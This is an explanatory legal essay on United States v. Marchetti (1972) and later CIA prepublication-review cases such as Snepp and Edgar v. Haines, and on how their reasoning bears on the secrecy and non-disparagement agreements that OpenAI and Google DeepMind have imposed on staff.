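# United States v. Marchetti (1972): secrecy contracts for insiders, from the CIA to AI companies

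## What did the court decide in United States v. Marchetti?

*United States v. Marchetti* (1972) is a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states. Three judges held that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could enforce the secrecy promise Victor Marchetti signed when he joined, even after he had left. He had to submit his writing about intelligence to the agency before publication, and the agency could block only material that was classified and not already public. AI companies also bind their staff with secrecy contracts, and how relevant the ruling is to those contracts depends on the judges' reasoning.

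### The terms

Marchetti signed a secrecy agreement when he joined the CIA. This is a contract in which a government employee promises not to disclose protected information, which here meant information the US executive had formally classified as secret for national security reasons. Private employers use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid passing on confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the other party, even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. The CIA did not ask any court to enforce such an agreement against Marchetti.

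Prepublication review is a duty to submit writing to an agency or employer for clearance before anyone else sees it. A court order requiring such review is a prior restraint, which is an official order that stops speech before it happens rather than penalizing it afterwards. *Prior Restraints on Speech* (Kennedy, 2022) quotes a later Supreme Court definition that gives temporary restraining orders and permanent injunctions as the classic examples, and Marchetti was subject to one of each.

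### Marchetti and his manuscripts

Marchetti worked for the CIA from October 1955 to September 1969, for much of that time as an analyst of Soviet military affairs. In July 1968 he became Executive Assistant to the Deputy Director, Admiral Rufus Taylor, for nine months. Before that, in the agency's planning and budget office, he had handled the papers of the committee that ruled on proposals for covert action. Warner, one of the CIA lawyers who brought the suit, writes in *The Marchetti Case* that this gave him a view of the agency that extremely few employees ever got. Warner saw no evidence of serious disillusion before Marchetti left. Marchetti himself said in the interview *Former Spy Knocks CIA* that he had come to think the intelligence services were too big, too costly and stuck in a Cold War mentality, though he and the agency "parted friends".

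Marchetti mostly wanted to be a novelist. *The Rope-Dancer*, published in 1971, portrayed an inept "National Intelligence Agency" whose director was a Soviet spy, according to *Disillusioned CIA officer challenged secrecy rules* (Schudel, 2018). *Spook Turns Writer But His Old Boss, the CIA, Goes to Court* (*National Observer*, 1972) reports that he showed the novel to the CIA first. He did not show the agency "CIA: The President's Loyal Tool", his critical article in *The Nation* of 3 April 1972, beforehand. Taylor told the *National Observer* that the article hurt the image of authority but that he saw no outright security breach in it.

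Two unpublished pieces led to the lawsuit. In March 1972 Marchetti sent an article about his experiences as an agent to *Esquire* and six other publishers, and a non-fiction book outline to a publishing house. Mann (1972), in *Ex-CIA 'Spook' Enjoined*, gives the article's title as "Twilight of the Spooks" and reports that a CIA agent in New York obtained both manuscripts from a confidential source on 12 March. By Warner's account, they contained the names of agents, details of current operations and items that might have led other countries to break off relations. *Esquire* never ran the article and returned the manuscript at Marchetti's request after he signed with Alfred A. Knopf for the book. The book was still an outline when the courts ruled and appeared in 1974.

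### Why the Pentagon Papers decision seemed to help him

The law seemed to favour Marchetti. Hostility to prior restraint dates back to the English licensing system, which barred anyone from publishing without approval from church or state until it lapsed in 1695. In June 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against prior restraint in a case about classified documents. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation employee, had copied a secret government study of the Vietnam War and given it to reporters. The *New York Times* had printed three instalments when the Nixon administration obtained an order stopping the rest. According to MTSU's *New York Times Co. v. United States (1971)*, the justices lifted the order by six votes to three. They held that there is a heavy presumption that any prior restraint is unconstitutional, and that the government had not overcome it.

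The justices in the Pentagon Papers case did not agree on what would justify a prior restraint. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* collects their proposed tests. Justice Stewart required that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a transport ship already at sea. Justices White, Stewart and Marshall also gave weight to Congress not having authorised the executive to censor. A book that had not yet been written would have seemed hard to suppress under any of these approaches.

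The CIA's lawyers had already worked out an alternative to prosecution, based on private employment law. Warner writes that the agency had long regarded criminal prosecution of leakers as practically impossible under existing law, and a prosecution would in any case come after the secret was out. In the mid-1960s, when a different former employee threatened to publish a revealing book, the lawyers looked at how courts enforced agreements that protect a company's industrial processes from its former staff. They thought a valid contract should give the government the same protection. The threat passed, and the lawyers filed the papers away. In late March 1972, Warner and the CIA's general counsel proposed the idea to John Ehrlichman at the White House, conceding that no precedent involved the US government.

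The contract claim also required the government to prove much less. In a prosecution, Taylor told the *National Observer*, "You've always got to prove damage to the national security", and sometimes intent as well. In a contract case, the government needed to show only that Marchetti had broken an agreement he readily admitted signing. His lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union objected to this.

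### The trial court's order

On 18 April 1972, government lawyers went to the chambers of Albert V. Bryan Jr., a federal trial judge in Alexandria, Virginia, without telling Marchetti. They feared that he would take the disputed items straight to the press if they warned him. Bryan immediately signed a temporary restraining order. Marchetti asked him on 21 April to lift it, and Bryan refused. An early appeal also failed, although the appeals judges told the government not to interfere with Marchetti's witnesses.

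The trial took place on 15 May, partly behind closed doors. Bryan was reluctant to take the agency's word alone that an item was classified, but he did not ask whether it should have been. Warner recalls that when the item was an agent's true name, Bryan accepted a card bearing the name and the stamp "Secret" as sufficient proof.

Four days later Bryan issued a permanent injunction. Marchetti had to give the CIA thirty days to examine any writing, "factual, fictional or otherwise", that related to the agency or to intelligence, and he could not release any of it without authorisation from the Director or a designated representative. The order did not limit the Director to classified material. Barth argued in his *Washington Post* column, *Free Speech, Security and the CIA*, that this gave the Director complete power to censor a text that did not exist.

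### The appeals court's reasoning

Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth, writing for the appeals court, kept the substance of the injunction but narrowed its scope in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Victor L. Marchetti, Appellant* (Haynsworth, 1972). He agreed with Marchetti that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech limits the secrecy that the government can impose on its employees, "contractually or otherwise". That guarantee rules out restraints on information that is unclassified or officially disclosed. But it does not protect libel or bribery, and the Supreme Court had accepted in 1931 that the government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop transports.

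Haynsworth next argued that the government has a right to secrecy. He reasoned that intelligence work is part of the President's constitutional responsibility for national security, and that although citizens may criticise foreign policy, nothing in the Constitution requires the government to disclose information about it. He cited earlier Supreme Court remarks on the President's confidential sources and a case in which the government had stopped a contractor from revealing a torpedo's design.

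The third step in the court's reasoning was that the contract was a reasonable way for the government to exercise its right to keep secrets. Congress had made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods, and the court considered asking recruits to sign a secrecy agreement an appropriate way to do that. Marchetti could have refused to sign, but then he would not have been given the job or access to the secrets. Haynsworth acknowledged that criminal penalties might deter leaks, but he thought the possible harm was so great that the government was entitled to a firmer assurance in advance.

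Haynsworth added that the contract mostly put into words a duty that already existed. Confidentiality, he wrote, "inheres in the situation and the relationship of the parties", and the information was so sensitive that the law would probably imply a secrecy agreement even if nobody had signed one. This is the most far-reaching sentence in the opinion but also one of the least secure. Haynsworth hedged it with "probably", and he did not need it to decide the case because Marchetti had signed. He also tied it to foreign affairs and national defence, and he relied on the wording of the written agreement when he set the scope of the injunction.

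Eagle (1973), in *Constitutional Law*, a note in the *North Carolina Law Review*, found no explicit explanation in the opinion of how the court's reasons overcame the heavy presumption against prior restraint. Eagle pieced one together from the right to secrecy, the kind of information involved and Marchetti's position of trust. Eagle took the last to be the chief difference from the Pentagon Papers case, since the newspapers had no confidential relationship with the government. That seems right, but it leaves the demand for authorisation by Congress poorly met. Justice White had asked for express authorisation of prior restraints, and the statute that Haynsworth cited only made the Director responsible for protecting sources and methods from unauthorised disclosure.

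Critics also doubted that anyone can sign such a right away. Barth compared it to selling oneself into lifelong servitude, which the Constitution forbids even if a contract provides for it. Eagle reasoned that the government may not dismiss an employee for exercising free speech, so it arguably may not require people to give up free speech in order to be hired. Haynsworth held that Marchetti had not given up his rights, and that the agreement was "enforceable only because it is not a violation of those rights". Marchetti could still speak and write about the CIA, and criticise it as any other citizen might, but he could not disclose classified information that he had learned on the job and that was not yet public. Eagle was not convinced, and read the decision as allowing the government to require a waiver, at least where disclosure might reasonably seem contrary to the national interest.

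### The safeguards and Judge Craven's objection

Because the order was a prior restraint, Haynsworth attached conditions. The CIA had to answer promptly, within thirty days at most. If it refused permission, Marchetti could go to court, but he would have to start the case himself. Haynsworth cited *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 decision on film censorship, for the need for review. *Freedman* is stricter than his conditions, because it puts the burden of proof on the censor and requires a prompt decision by a judge. Eagle noted that a court reviewing a refusal would face no deadline, and thought a few days was ample time for the agency to check whether something was classified.

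The judge in such a case would decide only whether the information was classified and whether an earlier disclosure had already made it public. Rumour and speculation would not count as disclosure, because readers learn something from a former insider's confirmation that they cannot learn from a rumour. Judges were not to decide whether the information ought to be classified. Haynsworth's constitutional reason was that classification is an executive function. His practical reason was that an item that looks trivial by itself may matter a great deal to someone who knows the surrounding facts, which judges do not.

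This test is much easier for the government to meet than any of the tests from 1971. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and most of the study was still unpublished when the government went to court. If the justices had asked only Haynsworth's two questions, the government would have won. Eagle complained that a classification stamp would now protect material that was merely embarrassing to an official.

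Judge Braxton Craven, the third member of the panel, agreed with everything except the flat rule that no judge may ever review a classification. He was willing to presume that a classification was reasonable and to make the challenger prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it was "arbitrary and capricious". He expected the public's "right to know" to grow, and he thought protecting reasonable secrets did not require also protecting "the frivolous and the absurd". His proposal would have changed few outcomes, since a writer can seldom prove that a secret is pointless without access to the files behind it, but it would have given the agency some reason to classify with care. Eagle disliked the proposal because it still left the speaker, not the government, to overcome a heavy presumption.

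### The agreement on joining and the oath on leaving

Marchetti had signed two papers, and the court treated them very differently. In the agreement of October 1955, he swore never to reveal "any classified information, intelligence or knowledge" except in the course of his duties or with the Director's written authorisation, and he acknowledged that the information belonged to the United States. The passages that Haynsworth quoted do not mention manuscripts, and the exception for written authorisation is the closest they come to requiring prepublication review.

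The secrecy oath Marchetti signed when he left the CIA in September 1969 was far broader. It covered "any information relating to the national defense and security", including the agency's operations, personnel and finances, classified or not. Barth likened it to a vow of perpetual silence. Haynsworth declined to enforce the oath against unclassified information because doing so would violate the First Amendment.

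A footnote gives a second, non-constitutional reason. There was no apparent consideration for the oath. Consideration is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, and a promise without it is generally not an enforceable contract. Marchetti got a job and access to secrets in return for his signature in 1955 but nothing for the oath in 1969, so the oath had moral force but, in Haynsworth's words, "added nothing to the Government's arsenal of legal rights".

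### The Supreme Court's refusal and the final order

Marchetti asked the Supreme Court to take the case, with support from the Authors League and the Association of American Publishers. The Knoxville Journal's *A Man's Word* (1972), a largely unsympathetic editorial, quotes his side's warning of "a systematic scheme of censorship". On 11 December the U.S. Supreme Court (1972) refused to hear the case. Justices Douglas, Brennan and Stewart, all from the Pentagon Papers majority, would have taken it, but Marchetti needed four votes. The refusal did not endorse the lower court's ruling. Eagle hoped that the justices had refused only because the CIA had not yet censored any actual text.

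The appeals court had sent the injunction back to be narrowed. The revised version, dated 15 March 1973, barred Marchetti from disclosing classified information that he had obtained as an employee and that the United States had not itself made public. He still had to submit anything he wrote about the CIA or intelligence, including fiction, thirty days in advance. The stated purpose was now to avoid inadvertent disclosure of classified information. Marchetti therefore had to write his book for Knopf knowing that the CIA would read all of it first.

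## What happened to the book, and how did later courts extend the ruling?

Marchetti wrote *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence* with John Marks, a former State Department employee who had also promised to keep classified information secret. When the CIA reviewed the manuscript, it demanded 339 deletions. It withdrew about half in stages, starting after a meeting with Marchetti and his lawyer, but insisted on 168. Marchetti, Marks and their publisher, Alfred A. Knopf, sued for permission to print those passages.

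Knopf published the book in 1974, before the appeals court ruled, with blank spaces in place of the disputed passages and bold type for passages that the CIA had first cut and then released. According to MTSU's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the legal proceedings delayed the book by nearly a year, and it was the first publication that the US government censored in advance. It may not have been the first, because in 1972 the Fourth Circuit had cited an earlier injunction over a manuscript that Joseph Valachi wrote in federal prison.

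### Proving that a passage was classified

The suit went back to Judge Bryan in Virginia. In 1972 he had accepted a stamped card as proof that an agent's name was secret, but now he wanted more. Four deputy directors of the CIA testified that every one of the 168 passages revealed classified information. For most passages, they could not say who had classified the information, because the rules of the time did not require classifying officers to record their names. Bryan suspected that the deputy directors were classifying the material for the first time after reading the manuscript, which they denied. Late in the trial the government produced documents, most stamped "Top Secret" and many blacked out except for a single paragraph or sentence. Bryan reasoned that a stamp on a whole document did not show that anyone had judged a particular passage in it to be secret. He found that the government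 had proved its case for only 26 passages.

The appeals court thought Bryan had asked too much. Haynsworth (1975), in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, conceded that his earlier opinion had perhaps misled Bryan. In it he had told judges not to ask whether a classification was reasonable, and Bryan had compensated by demanding strict proof that the information had been classified at all. Haynsworth now required the government to show that each passage contained information that met the criteria in the President's executive order on classification, and that the information came from a document stamped as classified. Under a "presumption of regularity", the assumption that officials have done their duty unless clear evidence suggests otherwise, the government did not have to name the classifying officer, give a date or reveal the other contents of the document.

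The requirement that the information meet the official criteria was new, and it favoured writers. In October 1974 Congress had amended the Freedom of Information Act so that anyone who requested a record could have a judge decide whether the government had classified it properly. Haynsworth saw no reason to stop Marchetti and Marks from publishing what any citizen could force the CIA to hand over. Judges could therefore review whether information was properly classified, which is much of what Judge Craven had wanted in 1972. But they could rely on officials' testimony alone, without seeing the document, which gives an author little basis for a challenge. Haynsworth sent the 142 other passages back to Bryan for fresh findings, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

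The opinion also tightened the rule on what counts as public. Even widely circulated information did not count unless it had been officially disclosed. Marks and Marchetti had offered magazine articles as proof that the information was already out. At trial, Marks refused five times to say whether he was the articles' unnamed source, citing his right not to incriminate himself. Haynsworth did not want an official to be able to leak a secret and then cite the leak as permission to publish.

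One sentence in the 1975 opinion conflicts with the 1972 opinion, at least in wording. In 1972 the Fourth Circuit held that Marchetti "did not surrender his First Amendment right of free speech" by signing. In 1975 Haynsworth wrote that Marchetti, by signing and taking the job, "effectively relinquished his First Amendment rights". Haynsworth limited this to classifiable information that Marchetti had learned at work, and presented it as a refusal to change the earlier holding. The two opinions can be reconciled if nobody has a right to publish such information, because then Marchetti gave up nothing. The difference still matters for what an agency can put in a secrecy agreement. The Constitution limits the terms if the agreement is valid because it does not infringe free speech, but the main limit is whatever the employee agreed to if it is valid because the employee waived free speech.

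### Frank Snepp and *Decent Interval*

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in September 1968. In his agreement, he promised not to disclose classified information without authorisation and, separately, not to publish "any information or material relating to the Agency" without prior approval. The second promise was far more explicit about publishing than anything the court had quoted from Marchetti's 1955 agreement.

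Snepp spent four and a half years in Vietnam and was unhappy with how the CIA had withdrawn. In *United States v. Snepp*, Winter (1979) recounts that he repeatedly asked the agency to study its failures there and that he had a publisher and an advance before he resigned in January 1976. He told CIA colleagues that he would submit his manuscript but never did. In *Decent Interval*, published in November 1977, he accused the agency of distorting its intelligence reports, feeding false information to journalists and failing to evacuate its Vietnamese agents and employees.

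The government sued in February 1978. When Snepp's lawyers asked whether the book contained classified information, the government replied that it was not claiming that it did "for the purpose of this action". Judge Hoffman, a member of the appeals panel, pointed out that this was not an admission that the book was free of secrets. The answer removed the issue from the case, and the trial judge then stopped the defence from exploring it.

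### What should happen to the $60,000?

Snepp had received about $60,000 in advance payments by the time of the suit. The trial court, the appeals court and the Supreme Court all agreed that he had broken a valid agreement and had to submit his future writing, but they disagreed about the money.

The trial judge imposed a constructive trust, a remedy that treats the profits of a wrong as belonging to the wronged party. Snepp would have to hand over only what the book earned, which meant the $60,000 and all later royalties, and the government would not have to prove any financial loss.

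Winter, who had joined both of Haynsworth's opinions, reversed this part of the judgment. The government's claim to the profits depended on a breach of fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty owed by someone in a position of trust. Winter accepted that Snepp had such a duty not to disclose classified information. But because Snepp had a First Amendment right to publish everything else, Winter considered his duty to submit unclassified material only contractual. The government could recover a token sum for the breach of contract, plus punitive damages if a jury found that Snepp had deceived the agency. Depending on the jury, Snepp might have kept nearly all of the $60,000 or lost more than that.

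In February 1980 the Supreme Court restored the constructive trust by six votes to three in *Snepp v. United States*. The majority treated the duty to submit as part of Snepp's position of trust, so he betrayed that trust whether or not his book contained secrets. It reasoned that a former agent who relies on his own judgment may reveal something that the CIA, with its wider view, would have known was harmful. The CIA's Director, Stansfield Turner, had testified that some sources had stopped working with the agency and that foreign intelligence services had complained about Snepp's book and others like it. The majority thought token damages would deter nobody, and that a trial over punitive damages might force the CIA to reveal what it wanted to protect. It called a constructive trust "swift and sure" and said the remedy could not take more than the author had gained from the breach.

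The majority dealt with the First Amendment in a footnote. It called the agreement a "reasonable means" of protecting both secrets and "the appearance of confidentiality". It added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without an express agreement. Haynsworth had made a similar point in 1972, but neither court needed it to decide its case.

### Justice Stevens's dissent

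Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, argued that the profits did not come from the breach. If Snepp had submitted the manuscript, the CIA would have had to clear it unchanged because it contained no classified material, and he would have earned the same $60,000. Taking the money would therefore unjustly enrich the government. Stevens would have accepted a constructive trust over profits from confidential information, but he found no statute, contract term or earlier case that supported one here.

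Stevens seems to have the stronger argument on the law of unjust enrichment. The majority's real concern was deterrence, and Winter had already observed that punitive damages exist for that purpose. The weak point in the dissent is that Stevens takes the government's concession at face value, even though the government had never said that a review would have found nothing.

Stevens also compared the duty to submit with a private employee's promise not to compete. Courts enforce such a promise only if it is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, does not harm the public too much and is no longer or broader than it needs to be. Snepp's promise had no end date. The Supreme Court majority answered that the private law on such promises "simply has no bearing" on a contract that the Director of the CIA makes to carry out a duty imposed by Congress. The agency's lawyers had found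 their original theory in private employment cases, so the CIA got a private employer's remedies without the limits on them.

Stevens also worried about the majority's remarks on "detrimental" unclassified information. He denied that the CIA could censor unclassified writing because it thought publication harmful, and he did not read the majority as allowing an injunction on that ground. The order against Snepp supports his reading. As quoted in a later Justice Department filing, the order gave the CIA thirty days for review and let it withhold approval only for material it determined to be classified.

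Stevens's last complaint was procedural. The government had asked the justices to consider the constructive trust only if they agreed to hear Snepp's own appeal, and had told them that punitive damages appeared to be sufficient. The majority decided the question anyway, in an unsigned opinion, without full briefing or oral argument. MTSU's *Snepp v. United States (1980)*, which relies on Snepp's later memoir, reports that the justices had at first voted to deny both petitions. Only Justice Powell, a former intelligence officer, objected, and his draft dissent grew into the majority opinion. The decision is nonetheless binding, and it is the Supreme Court's main authority on prepublication review.

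### From what a book reveals to whether the author submitted it

*Marchetti* limits what the CIA may cut. Under *Snepp*, an author who publishes without review can lose all the income from the book, even if it is a harmless memoir that would have passed review. The government also has good reason not to claim that an unreviewed book contains secrets, since it can win the profits without proving that or opening its files.

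The decision left some confusion about who must go to court when author and agency disagree. Haynsworth had put that burden on Marchetti. The Supreme Court majority, answering the charge of censorship, wrote that the CIA "would have borne the burden of seeking an injunction" and cited Haynsworth's two opinions in support. Stevens described the 1972 opinion more accurately, citing it as requiring the author to ask a judge to review the agency's refusal.

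Judges have since somewhat strengthened their review of what agencies cut. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the CIA's deletions from an article by Ralph McGehee, a former officer. It held that judges must decide for themselves whether the agency classified the material properly, while deferring to reasoned and detailed explanations. This goes further than checking whether the material was stamped classified, but the author still has to argue against reasons that only the agency can fully check.

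Authors who skipped or abandoned prepublication review have done badly. A former CIA officer who wrote as Ishmael Jones published *The Human Factor* without permission. His lawyer, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), complained that after 18 months of review the agency would let him publish nothing but footnotes. The judge did not find the question difficult and thought *Snepp* "would control". FAS's *Pre-Publication Review as a Secrecy Battleground* reports that prosecutors then prepared to confiscate the book's proceeds.

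Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked documents on government surveillance in 2013, did not submit his memoir *Permanent Record* either. The Nation's *Edward Snowden Didn’t Reveal Anything Confidential in His New Book* predicted that the government would win for that reason alone. The government won in December 2019, and the court later awarded it more than $5 million from the book and Snowden's paid speeches.

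John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted his book for review but published it without final written clearance. Fortune (2020) reported that the career official who had edited it line by line told him in April 2020 that it no longer contained classified information. Another White House official then began a further review and said that some passages were classified. Bolton's lawyers called this an attempt to censor an unflattering book. A judge refused to stop publication because copies were already circulating, but the government could still pursue the profits. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court relied heavily on *Snepp* when it rejected Bolton's First Amendment arguments. The Justice Department dropped the suit in June 2021, under a new administration.

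### The dispute over the system today

In 2019, five former government employees challenged the whole system by suing the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, represented them with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Its case page, *Edgar v. Haines*, puts the number of people under such restrictions in the millions. That figure comes from an advocate and includes military personnel as well as intelligence staff.

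The plaintiffs complained mainly of vague rules, delay and needless cuts. Richard Immerman, a historian, waited about six months for a decision on a history of the CIA. The ACLU says all the cuts concerned publicly sourced material, some of which the CIA had published itself. After he appealed within the agencies, they let him print roughly 80 per cent of what they had first removed. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited eleven months for a decision on *Whistleblower at the CIA* and believed the agency's changes were all meant to spare it embarrassment. Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence official, accepted cuts he thought unjustified because he did not want to delay his book or harm his relations with the reviewers. He and others also said they had left some pieces unwritten. Such self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves no manuscript to compare with the published text.

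A Knight Institute reform proposal also alleges that authors' viewpoints influence some decisions, and Bolton's second review gives the allegation some support. Such favouritism is difficult to prove in court. Snepp had shown that two other former employees published books about the CIA without review and that the government did nothing, but Winter rejected the comparison because Snepp had not shown whether those books were critical of the agency.

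The government won the 2019 case. In *Edgar v. Haines*, Niemeyer (2021), writing for the same appeals court that had decided *Marchetti*, compared review to a funnel, in which agencies ask for a wide range of material because an author may not recognise a secret, but remove only the small part that is classified or otherwise sensitive. He shared Haynsworth's concern about former officials confirming rumours. On delay, he noted that the agencies set themselves targets, such as generally 30 days at the CIA and 25 days at the NSA, and he held that a few slow reviews of whole books did not make the rules unconstitutional in every case. Immerman's appeal can support either side, because it shows that authors can get bad cuts reversed but also that most of the first cuts to his book were unnecessary.

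Niemeyer quoted the 1975 sentence about relinquished rights, not the 1972 sentence denying that any had been surrendered. He concluded that the plaintiffs had "knowingly waived" their right to challenge the duty to submit, and that this was almost enough to decide the case. He still examined the rules, but asked only whether they were a reasonable way to protect secrets. He also accepted cuts to some sensitive but unclassified information, which Haynsworth's 1972 opinion had barred the CIA from censoring. In May 2022, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

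Disputes with the CIA continue. In July 2026, *Navy veteran who beat CNN in court* (Flood, 2026) reported Zachary Young's complaint that the agency had ordered him to delete his memoir *American Spy* and burn the paper copies.

A prior-approval rule that was not aimed at secrets has fared worse in court. In February 2025 the US Military Academy at West Point began requiring faculty to get approval before speaking or publishing in their areas of expertise while identifying themselves as West Point professors. Tim Bakken, a civilian law professor there, sued. According to Duke Law, he had a contract for a book critical of the academy. Bloomberg Law's *West Point Faculty Speech Restrictions Paused by Federal Judge* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Judge Cathy Seibel blocked the policy for civilian faculty while the case continues. She found that the academy had not shown that the harms it described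 were real and not "post-hoc rationalizations". Turley (2026), in *West Point Professor Challenges Ban on “Un-American, Divisive…Radical, Extremist, and Irrational Theories”*, warns that the case could still fail because federal employees may have to take such disputes to an administrative board first.

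## Does the reasoning apply to AI companies' agreements?

*Marchetti* and *Snepp* were both about government employees, so applying them to AI companies requires inferring from the judges' reasons. The clearest tests are OpenAI's exit papers, in use until May 2024, and the employment contracts of some Google DeepMind staff in London. Besides requiring secrecy, both prohibited criticism for life.

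### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. By her account, which Willison quotes on his blog, it forbade them ever to criticise the company or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the share-like units they had already earned as part of their pay.

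An OpenAI letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign or lose their units. But in two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when former employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. TIME puts the equity he risked losing at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was still not free to say everything he knew, because he had agreed to confidentiality obligations when he joined.

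OpenAI soon retreated. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision "should never have been something we had in any documents". *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* also quotes him saying he had not known about it. Gizmodo reported that Vox then published documents containing the equity terms, which Altman and other executives had signed. His signature shows that he approved the terms, but not that he had read them closely. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

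In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous reporting channels, and to tolerate open criticism as long as staff protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request is far more ambitious than the others because it would override an ordinary NDA.

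The signatories' public allegations contained little detail. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint concerned Microsoft, which some employees believed had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the signatories' agreements may explain the lack of detail. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it while the agreements remain in force.

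### The clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts. She told the BBC about her concerns even though her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Colleagues in Britain then found similar clauses in their own contracts. The *Washington Post* reported the dispute on 3 November after reading one contract and interviewing two employees. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, but Google has not disclosed how many people it covers.

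Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. Google also removed the ban on criticism after employment from new contracts. A spokesperson, quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

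Existing contracts stayed as they were. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that staff wanted the wording removed from those too. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) quotes one of the *Post*'s interviewees as saying that if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". On 1 December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that Google was looking to amend the old contracts as well, but quoted no company statement saying so.

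Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI laboratory with such a restrictive clause. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledged in July 2024 that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns about the company or revealing that the clause existed, and it retained that promise in its 2025 revisions. A researcher named Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. He told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested. Like anyone who leaves early, he gave up pay he had not yet earned, whereas OpenAI had threatened pay that people had already earned.

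### A private company instead of the government

The First Amendment limited what the CIA could demand of Marchetti, but it does not bind OpenAI or Google. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) also left former employees little room to argue that it binds the judge who enforces the companies' contracts.

Dan Cohen, who was working for a Republican campaign in Minnesota in 1982, gave reporters court records about an opposing candidate after they promised not to name him as the source. Two newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job. The justices held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from a claim based on the broken promise. Justice White accepted that a court exercises government power when it enforces a promise, but he reasoned that the law holding people to their promises applies to everyone and that the newspapers had imposed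 the restriction on themselves. *Cohen* was about damages after publication, so a company that wanted a judge to stop a book in advance would still have to deal with the law on prior restraint.

Haynsworth refused on First Amendment grounds to enforce the full breadth of Marchetti's exit oath. A private company asking for an equally broad promise would not face that constitutional limit, so it can in principle demand broader secrecy than an intelligence agency can.

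Contract law also limits which terms a company can enforce. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, judges can refuse to enforce a term if a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Judges weigh the parties' justified expectations, any forfeiture that refusing enforcement would cause, and how strongly statutes and earlier decisions support the policy. The word "clearly" favours the company, and a general belief that the public ought to hear about AI risks will count for less than a statute that protects such warnings. The *Restatement* is a weaker guide for the DeepMind staff in London, since English courts would presumably apply English law.

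### Secrets and criticism

Haynsworth's reasoning applies best to ordinary NDAs. He suggested that the job itself creates a duty of confidentiality, and private law has a similar rule. An employee who learns a trade secret at work usually has to keep it secret even without a written promise.

The reasoning in Marchetti does not carry over to non-disparagement clauses. Haynsworth relied on Marchetti's freedom to criticise when he upheld the agreement, and the OpenAI and DeepMind clauses took that freedom away. Kokotajlo's case also suggests that OpenAI did not need its exit papers to protect secrets, since he refused to sign them and his earlier confidentiality obligations continued. For someone in his position, the new agreement mainly added a ban on criticism.

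In *Overbey v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore* (2019), the same appeals court considered a promise not to criticise. Ashley Overbey had settled a claim of police brutality for $63,000 and promised not to disparage the city. When she answered hostile comments on a newspaper's website, Baltimore kept half the money. Two of the three judges refused to enforce the promise because the public's interest in hearing about police misconduct outweighed the city's reasons for silence. Baltimore is a government body, so the ruling does not bind private companies. But the judges used a balancing test much like the *Restatement*'s, and a lawyer for a former AI employee would probably get more help from *Overbey* than from *Marchetti*.

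### Deadlines and judges

The CIA had to answer Marchetti by a deadline and apply a standard that a judge could check. The reported terms of OpenAI's exit papers included no similar requirements for the company. They set deadlines for the employee and required disputes to go to private arbitration.

Google's assurance gives its former staff some protection. English courts can hold a party to a promise not to insist on its contractual rights if someone else has relied on that promise. But a company can often withdraw such a promise by giving reasonable notice, and a former employee may not want to go to court against Google over whether its assurance is binding. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

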